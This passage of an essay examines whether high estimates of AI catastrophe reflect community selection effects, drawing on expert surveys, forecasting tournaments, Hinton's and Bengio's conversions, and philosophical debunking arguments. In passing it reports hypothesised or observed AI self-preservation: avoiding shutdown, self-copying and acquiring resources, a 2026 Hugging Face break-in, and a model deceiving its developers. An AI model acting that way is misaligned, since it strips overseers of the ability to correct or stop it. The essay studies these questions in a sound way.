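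Selection of this kind affects most research on the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, cautions that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed about automating AI research, 10 came through recommendations from other participants or contacts made in the MATS training programme. The team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which would have helped balance the sample, but most of the 182 people it invited never took part.

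### What happens when researchers hear the arguments

Giving the arguments to people who didn't seek them out is a better test of whether exposure matters. In the same survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and had them rate the nine statements before and after reading it. One text, by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, was about the problem of giving machines the right goals. Another was an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies, and a third was a dramatic forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

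The 87 people who got that far became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects, even though Aschenbrenner's was written to alarm and the *WIRED* article wasn't. Readers found Russell's the most plausible. With about 22 people per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and reading for under five minutes is very different from spending years in the Berkeley community. The result does count against the idea that a page or two of these arguments is enough to convince an expert.

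In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted work to one of two big machine learning conferences. Gates described two arguments and asked whether each seemed valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

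At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the first argument valid. About 40 had heard of AI alignment before the interview, and they accepted the argument a little more often than the others did. But 30 of the people who accepted it had never heard of alignment, which is roughly half of those new to the idea. Many researchers therefore found the central worry reasonable the first time they heard it, without having spent time among rationalists.

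Gates emailed the researchers again five or six months later. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Asked about their work, 15% said they had done something new because of the interview, though none of them had shown an interest in alignment research during it.

Gates's interviews are the best evidence that hearing the arguments changes researchers' minds, but they have weaknesses. The follow-up asked whether beliefs had changed but not in which direction, so a researcher who came away more confident that the worry was silly would also have answered yes. It didn't ask for probabilities either. The invitation offered payment for a conversation about how researchers see AI and didn't mention safety, which should have avoided attracting people with strong views about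 it. But Gates told a LessWrong reader that few people had replied, and that this had biased the sample towards friendly ones. Friendly people may also be more likely to say that an interview affected them.

Gates could not use researchers' sympathy for the arguments, or when they expected AGI, to predict whose beliefs would change. More sympathetic researchers tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37, and to have more influential publications. Stronger researchers may be better at seeing the force of the arguments. Researchers at places like Stanford and Berkeley may also be the most likely to have friends who believe the arguments.

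The Harvard event of March 2026 provides estimates from before and after an argument, though from members of the public. The main speaker, Nate Soares of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men wrote together, pairs the before and after survey answers of 89 people. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

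| How much attendees already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers moved most, as we would expect if exposure creates worry. People who had already read a great deal about the subject had little left to hear, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. The hour-long talk raised the audience's average estimate by 6 points, but that average had started 34 points above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Part of the 34-point gap comes from the wording, since the Harvard version told people to assume that nobody would do much to impede AI companies, and part comes from more than two years of progress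 in AI. Most of it probably comes from who chose to attend, which would make selection a larger effect than the talk.

Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so some of the rise may also have been politeness towards the speaker or a brief change in mood. The speaker helped measure the talk's effect, which is another reason for caution. Even taken at face value, the results are weak evidence about people who hear such talks every week. The gains shrank as familiarity grew, so later talks would probably add less than the first, unless being around other members of the community has an effect beyond that of the arguments.

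### Which arguments people find

Sempere distrusted high estimates mainly because selection applies to arguments as well as to people. The case for AI catastrophe has had far more sustained work than the case against it, partly because someone who hears it and puts the odds at one in a million won't devote a career to refuting it. Sempere compared the case for catastrophe with medieval proofs of the existence of God. Generations of able people worked on those proofs, and a student could easily be unable to say what was wrong with them, but that is poor evidence that they were sound.

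Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, reposted the economist Philip Trammell's more exact account of how this works. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who aren't impressed leave. Those who stay raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. Suppose the case has five steps, and each step persuades 70% of the people who hear it, whether or not it is sound. Of 1,000 people, 700 accept the first step, 240 stay to hear the fifth, and 168 accept it. Now 70% of the people who know the whole case believe it. If all 1,000 had heard all five steps, the same 168 would have believed it, or 17%.

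Believers in this position feel very secure because, whichever step a sceptic rejects, most people who have heard that step accept it. Noosphere89 also quotes a writer who points out that a movement with an off-putting first step would hear fewer objections to its later steps, much as an implausible scam email puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay.

This filter would produce the correlation in Field's survey even if the argument for catastrophe were bad, because the experts who found it unconvincing would have stopped reading before they learned its vocabulary. Gates's interviews are a partial check, since the people interviewed hadn't chosen to hear the arguments. About half of the newcomers accepted the argument, far more than the 17% in the example. But they heard only two steps of the full case. Someone can agree that a machine may not do what its designers intended and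 still doubt that it could take over the world.

A related problem is how people weigh arguments, rather than which ones they find. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) suspected that people thinking about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. If there is some pressure to build AIs that pursue goals, they assume that such AIs will arrive almost at once, and if a regulation wouldn't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She added that this description might be unfair. If she is right, individually reasonable arguments could still add up to an estimate that is much too high. The EA Forum comment *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* argues that effective altruists underrate how qualitative their case is and how dangerous that is when combined with selection. Verbal arguments are less likely than measurements to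 contradict the person who makes them.

### Sceptics inside and outside

The communities have also looked for arguments against danger. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the standard argument step by step and lists the holes she saw in it. Her group had earlier examined the claim that AI will leap from harmless to overwhelming. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she explained that the group had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. In 10 of 38 trends, they found a clear jump equal to a century of progress at the old rate. Such jumps do happen, but not often enough to expect one without a specific reason, and she thought several of the arguments for expecting one in AI were weak. Grace had been a junior employee at MIRI, where she helped edit Yudkowsky's paper on the same question.

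Others gave sceptics a platform or offered them money. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview that goes through Bostrom's case in detail. The contest Bates entered offered money to people who could persuade the organisers to change their estimates. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer questioned 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Interviewees said the field's mistakes included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument and too little independent thought.

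The communities allow some doubt, but only within a narrow range. Everyone interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* already believed to some extent that AI is an existential risk. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters noted that Garfinkel and Rohin Shah count as sceptics in these circles, although both consider AI a very big deal. Sempere himself put the chance of doom at around 10%, twice the median that AI researchers gave in 2023.

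The MIRI employee who answered Sempere thought selection among arguments was a minor problem. The employee argued that people have debated AI risk for decades, so anyone can look up the main points on each side and judge them, and that by the time a community is looking for its thousandth argument, the important ones are already public. The employee also disputed that MIRI had an incentive to be pessimistic, saying that Yudkowsky founded it to bring about AGI as fast as possible and only later concluded that AGI was dangerous, and that Peter Thiel, its first big donor, stopped giving when he found it too pessimistic. Sempere was unconvinced, and replied that nobody is paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute".

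Readers allow for this imbalance in different ways. An employee of 80,000 Hours, commenting on the essay, found the arguments of the most worried people persuasive but lowered their own estimate to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. The commenter added that people who expect others to discount their numbers have a reason to exaggerate them. Raemon, a LessWrong user, had been wary of clever arguments for AI risk but became convinced over about four years, partly because the critics Raemon read, including Hanson, didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Reading the other side's best work is a better test than counting how much each side has written, though a reader who has spent years with one side's concepts may find it hard to recognise a good objection that doesn't use them.

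Outside critics were as free to look for flaws as the communities were to look for dangers, and there were far more critics. The MIRI employee argued that machine learning researchers have social and financial reasons to say that their own field is safe. Most of them have had a stronger reason to ignore the question, because a careful rebuttal of a view they consider silly would have taken months and done nothing for their careers. That explains why individual academics stayed silent better than it explains why AI companies did. In 2012 a company lost little by ignoring the subject, but by 2026 protesters and legislators were demanding bans that would cost the industry a great deal of money, and any company that could have bought a decisive rebuttal had a strong reason to do so.

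## What do people outside the communities conclude?

If shared priors produce the high estimates of catastrophe, careful people who don't share those priors should give lower ones, and they generally do. In a 2022 tournament, generalist forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. But AI has since advanced faster than either group expected, and the generalists underestimated it more. Two of the field's most eminent scientists, who built their careers outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities, have also become worried.

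### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Superforecasters are generalists whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers, had identified as unusually accurate in earlier contests. The questions in those contests were about such things as foreign elections and the price of gold, usually a year or two ahead.

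Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Tetlock, described its four stages in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts.
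3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for new forecasts.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For questions about 2100, they paid people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They had some evidence that this works from an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, in which people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and better than people paid for neither. The best-known results, however, are the participants' own beliefs, which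 the organisers did not reward.

| Question | Median expert in the subject | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes lead to extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | almost the same |
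| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% | 2% to 3% |

"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, so a permanent AI takeover that spared billions would not have counted. These figures would have been higher if the question had been about existential catastrophe.

The experts and the superforecasters agreed about asteroids, where the historical record gives a rate to start from. They disagreed about dangers with no such record, and the nuclear experts' estimates exceeded the superforecasters' by about as large a factor as the AI experts' did. People who study a danger may rate it higher than generalists do because they know more about it or because fear led them to study it. Neither explanation is specific to AI. Tournament participants who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the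 others, which suggests that some of the disagreement over AI is about how fragile the world is.

The superforecasters gave a low figure but did not dismiss the subject. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Who the experts were

The experts are a poor sample of outsiders. Karger called them a "convenience sample". The organisers wrote to university laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. One invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the EA Forum. It asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and quoted William MacAskill's praise for the project. Of the experts who took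 part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The headline figures combine experts who have these ties with those who don't, so they don't show whether the first group gave higher estimates. The 3% is the median of only 29 AI experts, the middle half of whom ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Suppose that 12 of the 29 had attended a meetup and were also the 12 most worried. The median of the other 17 would then be the ninth-lowest answer, which was probably close to 0.25%, so the experts without ties would look much like the superforecasters. If the 12 were no more worried than their colleagues, the others' median would still be about 3%. Ties to effective altruism could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, or none of it. The first case is extreme and improbable, but some correlation seems likely because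 the movement gives AI such high priority.

Other selection effects may have narrowed the gap. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would rather do crosswords or read than take part, because they thought the experts were wrong. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than their peers.

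The organisers also passed the communities' numbers on to participants. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates and survey results, four of which were 5%. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction at 22%, suspected that others treated Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of the group had reused Joe Carlsmith's calculation with their own probabilities. So the communities influenced even the forecasts that people made alone in the first stage. The superforecasters apparently had the same list and weren't much influenced by it.

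The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of extinction from AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. This is weak evidence that the groups agree, because the public's answers depended heavily on whether the question included examples of rare events. When Karger discussed this effect in 2024, he had not tested for it in the superforecasters or the experts.

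### Months of argument

The AI experts' median estimate fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved because the experts' median fell further, but their final median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because there was news about AI during those months and experts dropped out more often than superforecasters. He thought, though, that the experts who left would not have changed their minds much.

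Some of the disagreements were about deference. Karger described an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. They argued without making progress. The superforecaster was right that Ord's number alone adds little, but the book also contains arguments, which an exchange like that doesn't address.

Participants complained about the quality of the debate. One said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He said critics could argue that participants in any such study should have thought harder, but he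 knew of no study of these risks whose participants had done more work.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will embarrass them. One would expect extreme forecasts only at long range from people who spend too much time with those who agree with them, but also if AI were going to be fairly harmless for a while and then very dangerous. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence against the worried participants. Their misjudgment of other people's opinions is stronger evidence of a bubble, because it was a mistake whatever AI turns out to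 do.

### The follow-up with 22 people

A natural objection was that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how they chose two groups of 11 people.

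The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. So the sceptics came mostly from outside the communities and the concerned group mostly from inside or nearby.

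The sceptics heard the concerned group's case at length. They read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this may be the most important century, and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

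Most participants changed their estimates, but the two groups stayed far apart. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the study's definition of catastrophe. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which counts against misunderstanding as the cause of their disagreement.

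Much of the work went into looking for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. The participants and organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about expected economic effects and most measures of AI ability would shrink it even less.

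The groups also agreed on more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, from a list that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human wellbeing. One sceptic remarked that a 1% risk was high. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

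Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed most deeply about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before they would believe in a sudden end to humanity. The concerned group pointed to what happened to other species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents, and wanted a good reason to think that humans would fare better against something cleverer than themselves. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would persuade them more. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly traced disputes about extinction to different beliefs about cause and effect.

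Both groups also said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 would be that peers on their own side had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer who changes position has probably learned something, though they couldn't rule out social pressure. Such deference was as common among the sceptics as in the worried group.

A peer-reviewed account, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), later appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Its result is less surprising in light of *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Only about 34% reported a change in belief, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated, even though many of them could run an experiment together.

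### Priors or ambiguous evidence

People often treat the failure to agree as proof that priors determine people's estimates. At the start of the follow-up, the concerned group put the odds of catastrophe at 1:3 and the sceptics put them at 1:999, about 333 times lower. Ana and Ben's test result doubled the odds, so a sceptic would need eight or nine independent results of that strength to reach the concerned group's 25%. If both sides read the evidence the same way but start this far apart, two months of conversation won't bring their estimates together.

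Ambiguous evidence would also prevent agreement. If an AI system misbehaves in a laboratory test, one careful person may think this is much more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, while another thinks that tests designed to provoke bad behaviour will find some in any world. They can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about how much the result should change their estimates. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because ambiguous evidence moves people only a little, so their estimates stay close to their priors.

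The study gives one hint about which mattered more for the sceptics. They told the organisers that if an evaluator found the dangerous abilities described above, they would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to about 1%. That is a tenfold increase, so they weren't refusing to learn from evidence. Their estimate would still be only 1% because they had started so low. They also thought there was only a 1% chance of such a result by 2030. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 was a real demonstration of the sort the sceptics had asked for, though it didn't show that an AI system could keep itself running against all efforts to stop it. Nobody seems to have published what the sceptics made of it.

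Shared priors are a problem for both sides. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who typically begin with how often similar things have happened before. If that method fails for a technology with no close precedent, it will fail for all of them at once. The low estimates from outside the communities show that the high ones depend on assumptions that not every careful person accepts, but they don't show who has the better starting point.

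### How the forecasts have turned out

By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

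| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, lies behind all of them. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The experts were less wrong, but by a factor closer to three than to 65.

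Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technological change in general. They overestimated progress in clean energy by more than the superforecasters did. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Simple rules, such as assuming no change or a continuing trend, were more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

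The institute also checked whether the people who forecast best in the short run had higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and found almost no correlation. So neither people with high estimates nor people with low ones can claim that the best short-run forecasters tend to agree with them.

Since November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly for three years. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first results, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best described what had happened, but at launch it mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone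 who thinks there is a 51% chance of unmistakably explosive progress and a 49% chance of almost none has no obvious way to answer that question. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its wording. One critic also objected that even the slow scenario assumed too much, because in it AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that took an experienced person eight hours. That part of the objection is weaker now that AI agents often complete a day's programming work.

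Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that in July. Todd belongs to one of the communities whose judgment is in dispute, so he had some reason to welcome this result. But he also reported that he had predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

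This record should make people trust the superforecasters less about when powerful AI will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous such AI would be. In one set of the tournament's answers, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, or about 1% if AGI or something equally transformative arrived by 2070. So even if they became certain that it would, their estimate would still be a third of the experts'. The sceptics in the follow-up already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most thinking by 2100, so becoming certain of that would barely change their 0.12% estimate. Their figures imply that they thought such AI would almost never cause a catastrophe, while the concerned group's imply a chance of about 23%. Almost all of that disagreement is about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and nobody has a track record of predicting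 that.

Fast progress affects the danger in one way, by leaving less time to learn how to control AI and to regulate it. Several sceptics had expected society to adapt in time. Forecasters who expected this because they thought there would be decades of warning should now be more worried, but those who expected it because societies usually adapt have less reason to change their minds.

### How Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to worry

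Hinton and Bengio had both heard the argument for catastrophe years before they acted on it. In 2015, at a scientific meeting that Nick Bostrom also attended, Hinton told a *New Yorker* writer who was profiling Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He already thought, though, that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

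Hinton has explained the change largely through his own research. At Google he had been trying to run neural networks on hardware that used as little power as a brain. In a brain, knowledge is tied to particular cells and dies with them. A digital network can run as thousands of identical copies that train on different data, then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. People can share knowledge only by talking and writing, which is far slower. Hinton had assumed that making computers more like brains would make them more intelligent, but in early 2023 he concluded that digital networks might already be the better design. He left Google that May to speak freely.

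Bostrom had already listed easy copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence*, but Hinton seems to have reached the idea independently, and few people were better placed to judge it. His argument about motives is closer to the communities' version, since it is instrumental convergence in plainer words. His public estimate already takes into account the views of more sceptical colleagues.

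Bengio came to the arguments about AI risk through Stuart Russell. In October 2019 he joined a public Facebook debate between Russell and Yann LeCun about instrumental convergence, and he praised Russell's book on the control of AI, *Human Compatible*, which came out that month. He has said that he knew of the danger but thought it was too far away to matter, and that it is psychologically hard to accept that your life's work might do great harm. After using ChatGPT for some months, he decided that human-level AI might be only years away. His May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, sets out his reasoning as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. In it he worries that someone might build a dangerous AI deliberately, or that developers might do so by accident.

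That July he told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, and gave the ingredients:

1. a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade;
2. a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity on a large scale;
3. about a 50% chance that humanity would fail to hold off the attack.

If all three of Bengio's probabilities were 50%, their product would be 12.5%. To get 20% with the other two at 50%, the second has to be about 80%. The estimate leaves out AI that arrives after ten years, so a figure with no time limit would be higher. It also counts attacks by people, which many estimates of p(doom) exclude. Three years of rapid progress have made the first probability look reasonable or even cautious, but they provide much less support for the other two. Those are Bengio's judgment, and a superforecaster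 who agreed with him about the first could reject them without contradicting any known fact.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio could have been wholly independent of the communities, which had already written out most of the argument the two men adopted. They are also old friends who changed their minds within months of each other, so an outsider should give their agreement less weight than that of two independent judges. Russell doesn't come from either community, but his Center for Human-Compatible AI received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2016.

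But the timing doesn't suggest that Hinton and Bengio copied other people's views. They knew the argument for years without being much moved by it, and changed their minds when the technology changed. If contact with worried people had been enough, they would have become alarmed much earlier. LeCun had heard the same arguments, sometimes in the same conversation, and could test the same models, yet he remains convinced that the risk is negligible. These three men are a small sample, and a biased one, because a famous scientist who considers the danger and carries on working rarely makes the news.

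Bengio has moved closer to the communities since then. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, with money from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and others. His statements from the spring and summer of 2023 are therefore better evidence of what an outsider concluded than his later ones.

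## Does it count against a belief that it was learned from a community?

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, many younger practitioners can't say what changed their minds, because they first heard that AI might kill everyone from a friend in a student group or from a book the friend recommended. Imagine one of them, Maya, who puts the risk at 20% but suspects she would say 2% if she had joined the chess club instead. Critics of the communities think this should make her doubt her estimate.

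1. The people Maya met explain why she says 20%.
2. If she had met other people, she would say something else.
3. The process that led her to 20% doesn't track the truth. It would have taken her there whether or not AI was dangerous.
4. So she should be less confident in her estimate.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Someone who makes it only has to find a mistake in how Maya came to hold her reasons, not in the reasons themselves.

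### Oxford, Harvard and the first two premises

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, which are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, when going to Oxford was no reason to think it was right.

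Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts from Cohen's case. She calls a factor an irrelevant influence if it affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Maya's choice of student society is an irrelevant influence on her p(doom). But nearly everyone's beliefs about religion, politics and morality have such influences, and if one were enough to discredit a belief, hardly anyone would be entitled to an opinion on these subjects. Vavova therefore tries to work out which irrelevant influences should make someone doubt a belief.

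The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief. Maya might likewise believe that AI is dangerous because she met a researcher who showed her a model deceiving its developers. If a patient had never met her doctor, she might not know that she has high blood pressure, but she would still have it. So the first two premises can both be true of a justified belief.

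These points also apply to only some practitioners. Jaan Tallinn credits Yudkowsky's essays with convincing him, but Hinton and Bengio knew the arguments for years before they acted on them. When Vael Gates described the central worry to AI researchers who had never heard of alignment, about half of them found it valid, so many people in Maya's position might have accepted it from a stranger. Members of the communities also disagree too widely for membership to explain every estimate.

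Books don't determine what their readers conclude either. Émile Torres, now one of the communities' harshest critics, describes in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) reading Ray Kurzweil in about 2006. Kurzweil had written that a planet at Earth's stage has a better than even chance of getting through it, and called himself an optimist. Torres was horrified that anyone would accept such odds. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* then gradually persuaded Torres that nobody could stop the technology, and ten years later Torres was working as a research assistant on its sequel. Torres now rejects the claim that the technology is inevitable.

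### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. AI would be just as dangerous if nobody in Berkeley had ever thought about it, so no fact about rationalists can show that the risk is small. But a critic can legitimately doubt whether Maya judged the evidence well. If that doubt is justified, she has less support for her 20% estimate and should change it to whatever her remaining evidence supports.

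Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to explain when such a doubt is justified. You watch a short video, then read data suggesting that pets comfort chronically ill elderly patients, and the data convince you. Afterwards the experimenters tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half of the participants to find the data compelling, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that you weren't primed on the grounds that pet therapy clearly works, because you would be relying on the judgment that you now have reason to distrust. The experimenters might also have been primed at some point, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas you know there is a 50% chance that you were.

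Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must show independently that they are reliable before they can believe anything. Nobody could meet that standard, since nobody can prove from scratch that they aren't a brain in a vat.

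Her rule constrains both sides. Maya can't argue that her friends must be good judges because AI is dangerous. Her critics can't just say that her friends influenced her, because they need a reason to think the influence made her less accurate. One reason is that people who find the early steps of the argument unconvincing tend to leave before the later ones, so those who remain hear too much agreement. Another is that members sometimes count one person's opinion several times. The central argument is also older than any system like today's, and Bostrom could have published it in 2014 even in a world where advanced AI later proved easy to control. An argument can be right before anyone can test it, but the number of people it had persuaded by 2014 is weak evidence about how hard advanced AI will be to control.

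These reasons justify a discount, though not a precise one. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that she weighed the arguments well, in which case her estimate should stay at 20%, and a 50% chance that her friends swayed her and a fair weighing would have given 2%. Averaging the two gives 11%. The debunking argument nearly halves her estimate, which remains well above the typical AI researcher's 5%.

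Sometimes a person can't tell how much an influence mattered. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* covers "gray cases", in which learning about the influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the discovery can still give the person a practical reason to address the worry. Maya could read the best sceptics, or rebuild her estimate from scratch before looking at anyone else's.

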